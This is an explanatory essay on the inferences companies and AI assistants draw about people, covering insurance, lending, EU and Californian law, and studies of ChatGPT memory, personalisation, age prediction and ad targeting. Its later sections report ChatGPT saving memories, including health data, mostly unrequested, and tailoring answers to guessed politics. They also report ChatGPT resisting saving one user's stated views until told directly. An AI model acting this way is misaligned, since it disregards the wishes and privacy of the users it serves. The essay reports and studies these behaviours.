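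Relevance mattered in all three studies, but its meaning varied. Insurance customers considered a fact relevant if it related to claims, while ChatGPT users considered it relevant if it would help the assistant to help them. An inference can be relevant in only one of these senses. If Alice's assistant concluded that she had a chronic illness, that would be relevant to a life insurer's costs, but the insurer's knowing it would not help Alice.

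### Does acceptance make an inference legitimate?

Public acceptance of an inference might be evidence that a company may act on it, though acceptance alone does not give the company permission. The evidence is weaker if people don't mean what they tell researchers. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues warn of a possible "fairness paradox", in which someone calls a step-counter discount on insurance unacceptable, then buys the policy because it is cheaper. Similarly, 82% of Tran and colleagues' respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive, but 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT.

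Buying a product shows acceptance only if the buyer knows what she is accepting and could reasonably refuse. Kenn Dahl paid his higher premium before he learned that insurers had records of his braking, so we can't tell from his payment whether he approved.

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Fairness perceptions of algorithms and proxy information* (2020) describes a British experiment in which participants playing bankers chose between two lending strategies. Bank A used ordinary financial information and earned the banker £5. Bank B used an algorithm with more personal data and earned the banker £6.50. A third participant could then move money from one banker to the other, and moving 75p would make their earnings equal. When the description of Bank B was neutral, 17.5% of these third participants took more than 75p from its banker. The share rose to 33% when the description added that the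 bank's data could lead to different treatment by sex, ethnicity or social media use. Real payments can make people take such choices more seriously, but the third participants were moving other people's money.

The experiment also suggests that acceptance can shift. Participants took less from Bank B if they believed its algorithm was more accurate. Those who had first read about the banks using proxies also punished a tax-avoiding bank less than those who had read the neutral description. The Behavioural Insights Team suggests that people who see several contentious practices may start to treat them as normal. This was a side result about tax, so it is only a hint that people might get used to inferences too. If they do, a company could gain acceptance for its inferences simply by continuing to make them.

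How researchers ask a question can also change the answer. The Insurance Research Council's *Public Perceptions Regarding the Fairness of Insurance Rating Factors*, an industry survey from 2023, reports that majorities considered 11 of 14 car insurance factors fair. Seventy-five percent approved of using recorded driving data, compared with 50% for hard braking in Kiviat's survey. The Council left out "don't know" answers and reported only "fair" and "not fair", while Kiviat offered a neutral option. The questions and dates also differed, so the gap does not show that opinion changed.

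Kiviat notes that companies have a reason to promote morally appealing explanations for the data they use, as insurers did with credit scores. If acceptance made a practice legitimate, a company could legitimize its practices through advertising.

We also learn little from averages about the people an inference disadvantages. In the invented lending example, most borrowers would vote for using the odd trait because it makes their loans slightly cheaper, but their support would give the minority with the trait no reason to accept the surcharge. In the British experiment, women took more than men from the bank whose data might disadvantage women, though the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

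Kiviat's results are stronger evidence of what people reject than of what they accept. Respondents knew what the predictor was and had been told that it worked, yet most still objected to the use of groceries and browsing history. An insurer that used these could not plausibly claim, as companies sometimes do about hidden predictors, that customers would have agreed if they had known, so it would need some other defence. Respondents who approved of a predictor did not know how the company would get the data or who would pay more, and they might have changed their minds if they had learned either.

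The reasons people give can matter more than how many people give them. The point about night-shift workers would be good even if only one respondent had made it, because a nurse who drives home at 3 a.m. may pay for accidents caused by people driving home from bars.

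## Would a right to reasonable inferences solve the problem?

A nurse who drives home at 3 a.m. has a good argument against paying more for insurance because other people drive drunk at that hour, but insurers rarely have a legal duty to answer it. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) proposed such a duty in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, arguing that European data protection law gives people far more control over the data companies collect about them than over what companies infer from it.

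The GDPR gives people rights to see their personal data, correct it, delete it, object to its use and move it to another company. Wachter and Mittelstadt found that these rights weaken when a company has inferred the data, partly because the company can cite its own interests, such as trade secrets. They called inferences "economy class" personal data. A driver can correct a record of a trip she never made, but will find it much harder to dispute the conclusion that she is likely to crash.

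### Residence permits and exam scripts

Wachter and Mittelstadt traced this gap to rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In the joined cases YS and M and S, decided in 2014, applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the legal analysis officials had written about them. The Court held that the facts in the analysis, such as an applicant's name, nationality and religion, were personal data, but that the analysis itself was not. The applicants wanted to check whether the officials had reasoned correctly, which the Court said was not the purpose of data protection law.

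In 2017 the Court took a broader view of personal data. Peter Nowak, who had failed an accountancy exam in Ireland, asked for his marked script. The Court ruled that his answers and the examiner's comments, but not the exam questions, were his personal data, because information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. This suggests that inferences are personal data too. But Nowak could use his right to correct data only for mistakes such as a lost page or a mix-up with another candidate's script, not to dispute the examiner's judgment.

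Wachter and Mittelstadt compared the exam questions to a statistical model. On their reading, a borrower would have no rights over a lender's model, just as a patient who tells her doctor her height in centimetres gains no rights over the metric system. She could correct the lender's record of which phone she uses, but probably not its conclusion that she is unlikely to repay.

These rulings make sense where people have another way to complain. Exams would be pointless if candidates could correct their own marks, and a candidate who thinks the examiner was wrong can appeal to the exam body. Customers of private companies often have no such procedure. Wachter and Mittelstadt argued that even the GDPR's right to contest an automated decision may achieve little, because a challenge succeeds only if the decision breaks some standard, and few standards govern how companies judge people.

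The law was not settled in 2019. An advisory body of European data protection regulators had said that people could correct a score as well as the data behind it, but its guidelines did not bind the courts. Since then, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling has required companies to explain the procedure behind an automated decision, but not to show that the procedure is good.

### What a company would have to justify

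The proposed right would cover "high-risk" inferences drawn by analysing large amounts of data. An inference would be high-risk if it invaded someone's privacy or damaged their reputation, or was very likely to. It would also be high-risk if a company used it for an important decision and it was hard to verify because it was a prediction or an opinion. Wachter and Mittelstadt left open whether lawmakers should instead require both conditions. An important decision is one with legal or similarly significant effects. This is the GDPR's test for automated decisions, but the new right would also cover decisions in which a human takes part.

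Before using such inferences on a large scale, a company would have to establish:

1. why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant to the purpose or decision, and acceptable for it
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

Even when an inference is accurate, the harm that its source of data does to privacy or reputation would therefore have to be proportionate to the expected benefit, and the company should not be the only judge of that. Small-scale use would be exempt, so that companies could develop new methods and gather evidence that those methods work.

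The company would also have to tell people what it intended to infer, how far it relied on proxies for sensitive traits, and whether it used any counterintuitive link between the data and the conclusion. Wachter and Mittelstadt gave the example of judging creditworthiness by how someone clicks on a website. This duty is the most relevant to unanticipated inferences because it would let people learn of an odd predictor before it counted against them.

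Afterwards, a person could challenge an inference as inaccurate or unreasonable and offer further information. If a company infers that Jessie owns her home and she can show that she rents, the company should correct its records. But if the company predicts that Jade will default within five years, nobody can prove the prediction wrong today. Jade could argue that the data was irrelevant or incomplete, but the company could keep its prediction after listening to her. Wachter and Mittelstadt intended this because they wanted companies to stay free to make their own judgments.

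The protection this right offers would depend heavily on who checked the justification beforehand. A regulator with the power to stop an unjustified inference would protect even people who never complain. If companies only had to publish their reasons, a driver who must have insurance could read them and still have to pay the resulting premium.

Germany has tried a narrower version. From 2010, companies that predicted people's conduct for purposes such as credit scoring had to use scientifically sound methods and relevant, lawfully obtained data. They could not base a prediction on an address alone, and they had to tell people if they used the address at all. A 2018 law replaced these rules with similar ones, though the Court of Justice doubted in the SCHUFA case that they were compatible with the GDPR. Under a similar rule for insurance, the insurer would have had to tell the man at 83A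 that his address affected his premium, but not that the letter A did.

### When an inference counts as sensitive

European law is stricter about some traits. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids companies to process data that reveals traits such as a person's ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. A partner's name can indicate a person's sexual orientation, and the Court held that Article 9 covers data from which a sensitive trait can be deduced. In case C-21/23, decided in 2024, it added that an online order for pharmacy medicines is health data, even though the customer may be buying for someone else.

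Under these rulings, Jenny's pregnancy score would probably be health data, so a European shop would need her explicit consent or another exception to use it. The rulings would not help a borrower whose lender judged her by her phone, because neither phone type nor credit risk is on the list of specially protected data.

In November 2025 the European Commission came close to proposing the opposite rule in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*, a leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveals a sensitive trait. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that the statement "I am Muslim" would have stayed protected, but a record of visits to a health clinic would not. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, gave the example of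 a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones and infers from one employee's regular lunchtime visits to a clinic that he is ill. It warned that the draft would have let the company keep that conclusion on file for decisions about promotion.

The Commission dropped this change before it published the package. Anu Talus, who chairs the EU's board of data protection regulators, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

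But the broad rule is hard to apply because AI can make almost any data relevant to a sensitive trait, as even a Verfassungsblog critique (2025) of the leaked draft accepts. If a grocery list can reveal a pregnancy, a shop may not know which of its records Article 9 covers. CIPL's *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), from a think tank with corporate members, argues that overly broad definitions divert limited compliance budgets from the risks that matter to people. Wachter and Mittelstadt would avoid part of this difficulty by regulating conclusions, whatever kind of data they came from. The shop would then have to justify its pregnancy score without having to classify every grocery list.

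The package the Commission did publish also contained a change that affects inferences. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that data would not necessarily have counted as personal even if someone could use it to identify a person. A firm that scored devices without being able to name their owners might then have fallen outside the GDPR. Member states rejected this change in the position they announced on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

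They also accepted a provision on using personal data for AI. The Austrian campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), says it would generally let companies assume that their interest in using data for AI outweighs people's privacy. White reads it more mildly, as clarifying the legal basis and reminding companies to keep appropriate safeguards. If noyb is right, a company that used AI to draw inferences would seldom need consent, and people would depend more on rules about the inferences themselves. The text is not yet law. In December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the European Parliament had paused its talks because its largest group, the EPP, was divided.

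### Inferences as personal information in California

The European rulings left unclear whether inferences count as personal information, but California's Consumer Privacy Act expressly includes those a business draws to profile someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or abilities. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that people may therefore ask to see such inferences, including those a business generated itself, though the business may keep its algorithm secret.

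A Californian could therefore find out that a shop had labelled her as pregnant, but the shop would not have to show that the label was reasonable. Someone refused a loan could probably find out less, because the Act exempts information that lenders handle under federal financial privacy law.

Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, argues that American privacy laws, including California's, rely too much on records that people can see, correct or delete. A language model may hold no record of a person's income and still estimate it when someone asks. Ogbogu wants companies to audit what their models can infer. An audit would provide a useful warning, but a capable model can infer a great deal about almost anyone, so regulators would also need to know which inferences a company actually makes and how it uses them.

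### Inferences from other people's data

Rights of access and correction also assume that a person's own data is what matters. Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, argues that machine learning makes this assumption false. A company can find a pattern in many people's data and apply it to someone whose data it never had before. That person cannot anticipate which harmless facts to protect, and she has no control over the other people's data that makes those facts revealing.

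Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past borrowers with Android phones, of whom 200 defaulted. If one borrower has her file deleted, the default rate among the rest is still almost exactly 2%, and the lender can use that rate to assess her next application once it detects that she has an Android phone. Hiding the phone type may not help either, because in the German furniture study, blocking that kind of tracking was itself a predictor of default.

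European law may even make such models easier to build. The GDPR relaxes several rules when an organisation processes data for statistical purposes, and Wachter and Mittelstadt report that scholars disagree about whether companies can use this exemption. A company could not rely on it when applying the model to a particular person, but by then the people whose data trained the model might have had no chance to object.

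Solow-Niederman would have the law govern the relationships among the organisations that collect data, those that process it to draw inferences, and the people affected. The General Motors case shows why this could work. GM and the data brokers depended on each other, and the FTC's five-year ban targets that relationship, so it protects even drivers who never read a privacy notice. Regulators have fewer such relationships to target when one company collects the data, builds the model and makes the decision.

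### Presuming that the system is illegitimate

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, question whether companies and governments should use predictive optimisation at all. They define it as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. For example, a college uses predictive optimisation if it trains a model to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the best predictions, but not if it simply admits everyone with a certain test score.

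They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight important applications as case studies, and found at least partial evidence for each of seven objections in every one:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- Developers often cannot measure what they really care about.
- The data used for training rarely matches the people the system will judge.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict accurately.
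- Changing the algorithm cannot fix differences in how well it works for different groups.
- Giving people a proper way to contest decisions uses up much of the promised saving.
- People change their behaviour in response to the system.

Their invented state of West Dakota illustrates several of these. It replaces the minimum driving age with a model that predicts each applicant's risk of an accident, and expects 15% fewer accidents among teenagers. Accidents are rare, so the developers train the model partly on speeding violations instead. Wealth and neighbourhood turn out to predict risk, and some families move house to improve their children's scores. Parents can no longer plan when to buy a car, because they do not know when their child will qualify.

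Wang, Kapoor and colleagues conclude that predictive optimisation is presumptively illegitimate. Under this presumption, developers would have to show that a system is not harmful, whereas until now critics have usually had to prove that it is. Developers could not go ahead without satisfactory answers to a list of questions.

The presumption covers familiar predictors as well as strange ones, because a model that predicts default from missed payments is just as much predictive optimisation as one that uses phones. Some of the objections are also weaker in lending than in West Dakota, since default is close to what a lender cares about and lenders can check their predictions against repayments. A lender might therefore overcome the presumption for its system as a whole and still use a strange predictor in it.

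### A loan refused because of a phone

Freiesleben and colleagues start from the individual decision. They would give an applicant who was refused a loan the data the lender used about her, limited access to the model so she can test it, evidence of how much her result varies between equally good models, and a way to add facts. They argue that the GDPR already gives people in the EU some rights to this evidence. They appeal to the lender's own standards because most disputes never reach a court.

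A hypothetical lender approves loans when it estimates the chance of repayment at more than 95%. It estimates one applicant's chance at 96% based on her income and credit history, but lowers this to 94% because she uses an Android phone, and so refuses her the loan.

| Approach | What would change | What she might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Right to reasonable inferences | The lender must justify using phones before it does so | The lender may have to stop counting her phone |
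| Solow-Niederman's framework | Regulators govern how collectors and processors of data work together | The lender may never get her phone data |
| Presumptive illegitimacy | The lender must defend its whole scoring system | The lender may have to decide some other way |
| Contestability | She gets evidence with which to challenge the refusal | She may get the loan |

Under Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal, the inference is high-risk because it is an unverifiable prediction used to make an important decision. The lender could probably show that phones predict default, but it would have more trouble explaining why a phone is an acceptable basis for refusing someone a loan. For example, using the phone as a proxy for income would be hard to justify because the lender already knows the applicant's income.

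Contesting the refusal could help her sooner. She might resubmit her application with an iPhone and see the model approve it, which would show that the phone was decisive but not that the refusal was wrong. She would have a better argument if the lender had ten equally accurate models and six would approve her, because her refusal would then depend on which model the lender happened to choose. But winning would not remove the phone from the model, and the next Android user it refused would have to contest that decision separately.

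The approaches differ most if all ten models refuse her, the data is correct and she has no further facts to offer. Contestability would not help her then, because she could not show that the lender had made a mistake by its own standards. Wachter and Mittelstadt's test could still rule out the phone as an unacceptable basis. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues might reject the whole system, but their presumption would no longer apply if the lender replaced it with a handwritten rule against lending to Android users, since that rule would not use machine learning. They do not claim that everything outside their definition is legitimate.

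A right to reasonable inferences comes closest to addressing the use of predictors nobody could have foreseen, but it needs something like contestability to correct mistakes about individuals. It also works only if the lender publishes the rule early enough, and some applicants would then borrow a friend's iPhone to apply.

### Cost, vagueness, secrecy and accuracy

Justifying inferences costs money, which would burden small companies most. If the work cost €200,000 a year, a lender that made 100,000 loans would spend €2 on each, while one that made 2,000 would spend €100. Requiring justification only for high-risk inferences would reduce the cost. In the EU, lenders could also reuse much of the work that they or their suppliers will have to do for the AI Act.

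A bigger difficulty is that "reasonable" could mean accurate, easy to understand or morally acceptable. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter, describes a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. He applies his rule consistently, but it is arbitrary because it does not help the team win. By that standard, the phone is a reasonable predictor if it helps the lender avoid defaults, and so is the letter in a house number if it predicts claims. Wachter and Mittelstadt want a stricter test, and they deny that a practice is justified just because people have come to expect it. But they do not list which data is acceptable for which purpose. Until lawmakers or courts did so, companies could not be sure what data they were allowed to use, and customers could not predict it. The old German rule was less ambitious, but it clearly banned relying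 on an address alone.

Companies could also claim that their justifications would reveal trade secrets. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information that has commercial value because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Wachter and Mittelstadt expected the directive to cover inferences about customers as well as the models that produce them. The procedure in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, under which a regulator or court examines the claimed secret, could also work for justifications. A lender could tell applicants that it takes their phones into account, and show only the regulator how much weight it gives this factor.

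The right should not reduce accuracy much by excluding unreliable inferences, since a lender gains little from a predictor that does not work. Accuracy falls when the right excludes predictors that work but that a regulator finds unacceptable. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues point out that, across a range of tasks, simple formulas that people can work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning. That is a reason to doubt that lenders need complicated models, but they may still need a particular predictor.

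Some applicants would also lose if lenders had to ignore phones. A young applicant with a new iPhone and no past loans might get credit only because of the phone. A test of proportion could treat her differently from the woman at 96%. The test might let a lender consider a phone when the lender knows little else about an applicant, but not use the phone against someone whose income and repayments already show that she is a good risk.

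## What do AI assistants do with what they infer about users?

An AI assistant can use what it infers about a user in any answer, and there may be no decision to tell the user about. By contrast, a lender that counts an applicant's phone against her must at least tell her that it has refused the loan. OpenAI, Google and Meta have each described some of what their assistants store, guess and act on. Researchers have checked part of this by studying ChatGPT histories that users donated.

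### What ChatGPT saved in its memory

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the histories of 80 regular ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe or the United States, who had obtained their records through the GDPR's right of access. ChatGPT had saved a total of 2,050 memories about 65 of them. These were short notes, for example that the user was preparing for a job interview.

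Users seldom asked for these notes. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", found them in 84 cases (4%), and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% unprompted. A word search can miss requests, especially in other languages, and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in languages other than English. But the true share of requests is probably not much higher. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella used a language model to label 12,112 entries from 766 users, and only 0.6% showed any sign of a request.

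Dash and colleagues also report that 52% of the entries contained psychological information. Most of it was not especially intimate. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every entry that described a mental state, and 73% of these described a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Emotions appeared in 14% of them, or about 7% of all entries. Some notes were very personal, though, such as one saying that the user feared failure, particularly in major career decisions.

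The researchers' third main finding is that 84% of the memories were grounded in what users had said. The figure is the average share of words in a memory that also appeared in the text the researchers compared it with. That text included earlier memories as well as the user's messages, so ChatGPT's own memories could count as support for a new one. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that had triggered it, the average was 47%.

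In a more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings were unfair because the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o could not see. Most of what ChatGPT saved was therefore information users had given it, but up to 23% involved some inference. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user could have been choosing music for a friend.

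According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. Yet Dash and colleagues classed 7% of the memory entries they studied, about 140, as data that Article 9 of the GDPR specially protects. Health information was the most common kind, and 35% of participants had some in memory. The researchers found only 84 requests to remember anything, so dozens of the protected entries had no detectable request. The labels are imperfect, since GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on what counted as personal or specially protected data.

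Garimella found a similar mixture on a larger scale. About 65% of the entries contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how someone worked. But 23 were medical records, some with drug names and doses, and one entry held the username and password for a student's database.

### A tool that warns the user first

Dash and colleagues built a prototype, Attribution Shield, that checks a message before the user sends it. It predicts what ChatGPT would save from the message and warns the user if that would be sensitive. It then suggests how the user could ask for the same help while revealing less about themselves. For example, someone who writes that they really need to quit smoking cannabis could instead ask for strategies for quitting cannabis.

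In a test on about 36 messages, two of the researchers judged that nearly all the rewordings tied the content less closely to the user. About nine in ten rewordings still produced a useful answer. The researchers did not test whether a model could infer from the reworded message what the original had stated. A system that concludes that someone likes Nirvana because they asked for similar bands could also conclude that someone who asks how to quit cannabis smokes it. Removing a statement about the user may therefore still leave clues to it, as most of the paraphrases did in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

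Unlike telling people to be careful, the tool doesn't require them to notice the risk themselves. It also warns them while they can still change the message. A list of saved memories helps only after the message is sent, and only if users think to look at it.

### From a list to a summary

In June 2026 OpenAI began moving users away from this list. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the replacement, a background process that draws on many past conversations, works out what is useful to know about the user, and updates it over time. The older system relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. The new one also picks up things users mention in passing. In one example, a user asks for help with a trip to Singapore, and ChatGPT recommends restaurants with reservations over the city's food halls because the user dislikes cramped seating.

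In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT with the new memory followed users' preferences 71.3% of the time, up from 55.3% in 2025, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

ChatGPT's memory may also be harder to inspect now. Users see a summary of what ChatGPT knows about them, which they can correct by typing into it, though some can switch back to the older list. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of late October 2026, warns that the summary can leave out some of what ChatGPT draws on. A feature called Sources can show which past chat, file or email contributed to an answer, but it may not show every factor either.

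Removing a fact can take several steps. If a user selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT brings the fact up less often but keeps the source. To remove a saved memory fully, she must delete the memory, the chat where she first shared the fact, and any file or connected app that contains it. A temporary chat creates no memories, but she has to choose it before the conversation starts.

These controls work better for facts than for inferences. If ChatGPT has saved a note that Alice works in sales, she can correct it. But if it infers that she is ill each time it reads her old emails to her manager, there may be no saved entry to correct. She could delete the emails, but only if she realised that the inference came from them.

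### Answers that fit a guessed political outlook

In implicit personalisation, an assistant adjusts its answers to traits it has guessed about the user. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT does this with users' political leanings. They invented one user who favoured gun rights, opposed abortion and diversity programmes, and had concerns about vaccination, and another who held the opposite views. Neither mentioned a party or a country. A third, neutral user gave no opinions.

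The researchers either entered the opinions as custom instructions, a text in which users tell ChatGPT about themselves, or discussed them in chats until ChatGPT saved them to memory. They then asked GPT-4o eight questions on other subjects, each in a new chat.

When asked for three things that would improve the world, ChatGPT gave suggestions that included church programmes and secure borders if the custom instructions were conservative. With the liberal ones, it suggested universal education, action on climate change, and promoting peace and human rights. When asked for the world's three biggest problems, it listed climate change first for the neutral user and both versions of the liberal user. For the conservative user, it listed climate change third when the opinions were in memory, and not at all when they were in the custom instructions.

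The conservative user had said nothing about churches or borders. ChatGPT seems to have inferred from four opinions a whole outlook that often goes with them in the United States. Many people don't share the whole outlook. Someone may, on religious grounds, both oppose abortion and want her country to take in more refugees. She would get suggestions that match only some of her views.

Other answers hardly changed. ChatGPT described the effects of climate change in much the same way to everyone, and its choice of news stories had no clear relationship to the user's politics. The researchers also compared the wording of the answers with a standard measure:

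similarity = number of different words in both answers ÷ number of different words in either answer

On average, the answers the neutral user received were more similar to the liberal user's (0.31 to 0.32) than to the conservative user's (0.25 to 0.26). Karadal and Keküllüoğlu link this to earlier findings that ChatGPT leans left.

ChatGPT words its answers differently each time, and the researchers asked most questions only once per user, so it is hard to separate the effect of users' politics from chance. The conservative user's two sets of answers, one from memory and one from custom instructions, had a similarity score of only 0.23, slightly lower than the score between the conservative and liberal users' answers. The mentions of church programmes and border controls are more persuasive evidence than the word counts, but repeating each question many times would show how often they appear.

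ChatGPT's memory also recorded the two users' views unevenly. ChatGPT saved the liberal user's support for diversity programmes after a single message. It kept offering counterarguments to the conservative user's opposition and had still not saved it after 20 messages, so the researchers told it directly to remember. This was one attempt with one model, and the two accounts had different earlier conversations. Still, it suggests that users cannot assume an assistant's picture of them reflects what they have said most often.

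This kind of adjustment may benefit people who want answers that suit their values. But someone who asks what would improve the world may want ideas she hasn't considered. She sees only one answer, so she would need a second account to discover that another user gets a different answer.

### Bringing in facts that do not belong

An assistant can infer something correct about a user and still use it where it doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues, whose annotators found many overgeneralised traits, also tested whether models can identify when a trait is relevant. They paired 41 requests with traits extracted from real users' chats, making 3,969 combinations. Three people and five language models then judged whether each trait should affect the answer.

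Each human judge selected about 20% of the traits as relevant, while the models selected 40% to 60%. More than 60% of the traits the models selected were ones that most human judges would have ignored. One small model selected a user's creativity as relevant to answering a simple factual question because the explanation could refer to creative processes.

The human judges were assessing strangers' chats, and the users themselves might have wanted more personalisation. But the models' excess could be partly corrected. After the researchers trained the small model on human judgments, the share of its selections that people agreed with rose from 27% to 61%. In a separate trial on 250 extracted traits, a program flagged those with weak support and the model revised them. People then accepted over 90% of the traits, up from 58%.

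Several AI models that companies might use to test personalisation gave higher marks to answers that openly mentioned the user's traits, for example by starting with "Given your interest in machine learning". Human judges showed almost no such preference. A company that relied on these models for testing could therefore make its assistant more intrusive without making it more useful.

Google describes the same problem in its own assistant. In January 2026 it launched Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, photos, YouTube and search history. In a Google paper, *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026) calls the problem "tunnel vision". For example, a user who likes coffee shops might ask Gemini to plan a trip to Australia and get an itinerary full of coffee shops.

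Other errors come from misreading the evidence. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives the example of a father with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini might infer that he loves golf, when he goes there because he loves his son. Venkatachary adds that Gemini may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left.

Google sets one limit on sensitive conclusions. Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions about sensitive data like your health", but will discuss such data if the user asks. If it worked as intended, this limit would stop Gemini from using appointment emails to suggest a clinic unprompted. But Google describes it only as an aim, and health is the only example it gives. The anniversary dinner shows how much an assumption unrelated to health can hurt.

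App connections are off by default, so users who turn them on know that Gemini may read their email and photos, but they don't know in advance what it will infer. Gemini tries to explain which information it used, and a user can correct it in the chat or regenerate an answer without personalisation. Venkatachary acknowledges that Gemini sometimes misses corrections, so a user who says he doesn't usually eat steak might get another steakhouse recommendation a week later.

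Google also trains its models on users' prompts and the responses, along with the summaries, excerpts and inferences that helped produce those responses. It does not train them directly on a user's inbox or photo library. Woodward says the company takes steps to filter or obscure personal data before training.

### Deciding who is under 18

A bad restaurant recommendation does the user little harm, but ChatGPT's age prediction can change what a user is allowed to do. OpenAI announced its rollout on 20 January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists these signals: how long an account has existed, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user stated. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page from November 2026, also mentions the general topics a user discusses.

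If the system predicts that a user may be under 18, it can move the account to ChatGPT for Teens, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth or has used the adult version before. The teen version limits some features and shows no advertisements. It may also reduce graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes unhealthy dieting or extreme beauty standards, and roleplay that is sexual, romantic or violent. The user can still learn, write and ask questions.

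Age prediction in ChatGPT is meant to benefit children and their parents. It also benefits OpenAI, which wants to give adults access to some of the restricted content. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* describes age checks as a necessary first step towards giving adults that access.

OpenAI acknowledges that the prediction is imperfect, but it gives no error rate on its help page. A single rate would not be enough to judge the system, because the share of flagged users who are adults also depends on how many accounts belong to minors. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system flags 90% of minors and wrongly flags 2% of adults. If 100,000 of a million accounts belonged to minors, it would flag 90,000 minors and 18,000 adults, so one flagged user in six would be an adult. With the same error rates but only 20,000 accounts belonging to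 minors, it would flag 18,000 minors and 19,600 adults, so more than half of the flagged users would be adults.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many of the adults who complained objected less to the extra step than to a chatbot misjudging their age and having to share more personal details to correct the mistake. The signals could lead to some of these mistakes because a teacher who plans lessons with ChatGPT, for example, may discuss the same topics as her pupils.

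An adult misjudged as a minor has a better chance of correcting the mistake than most people in the earlier cases, because she can prove her age now, whereas a borrower cannot yet prove that she will repay a loan. When an account moves from the adult version, the user gets an email and a prompt in ChatGPT, and users can check in the settings which age group the system has put them in. They can then prove their age through Persona, an outside company, which may ask for a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting the account's age.

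Someone who objects to OpenAI guessing her age can usually stop it only by giving a selfie or an identity document to a third party, Persona. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. An appeal by selfie may replace a guess based on her habits with one based on her appearance. OpenAI says verification isn't available for every account, and it gives an email address for people who want to object to the use of their data.

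The system can also mistake a child for an adult. If it is about to remove the protections from a teenager's account, a parent who has linked that account gets a notification. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that only the teenager, not the parent, can verify the teenager's age. The teenager may not want to prove that he is too young for the adult version.

### Responding to signs of distress

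The case for acting without permission is stronger when an assistant infers that someone is in danger. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT can notify parents when it detects signs of acute distress in a teenager's conversations. This resembles Samaritans Radar, which alerted people's followers to worrying tweets, but here the recipient is a parent who has linked the account and has a responsibility to help.

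If the system overlooks a teenager who is planning to harm himself, he could die. A false alarm is much less serious, but a teenager who is not at risk may have an upsetting conversation with his parents and stop confiding in anyone. False alarms seem likely when the text is not about the user, as when a teenager writes a story about a suicidal character for school. Zhang and colleagues found that models sometimes treat the content of a task as a fact about the person who set it.

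A parent may also find it hard to tell whether an alert is right. OpenAI says that parental controls do not give parents access to conversations. This protects the teenager's privacy and makes it safer for him to ask for help, but his parents must then rely on the system's judgment or on what he is willing to tell them.

According to OpenAI, when adults turn off memory or personalisation in ChatGPT, this does not stop "limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations", and the same applies in temporary chats. OpenAI's memory page doesn't define these situations or describe how a user could learn that ChatGPT had judged her to be in one. It is reasonable to keep this use separate from the settings, because a person in a crisis may have turned memory off long before. But that doesn't justify her being unable to find out about the judgment later and dispute it.

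### Choosing advertisements from conversations

Advertising is harder to justify by the user's own needs. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and has since extended them to other countries. They appear on the free version and on Go, a cheaper subscription. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, as it stood in October 2026, says that the system selects advertisements using the current conversation and the advertiser's description of its intended audience. If a user allows personalised advertisements, the system can also use her past chats, its memories of her and her responses to earlier advertisements.

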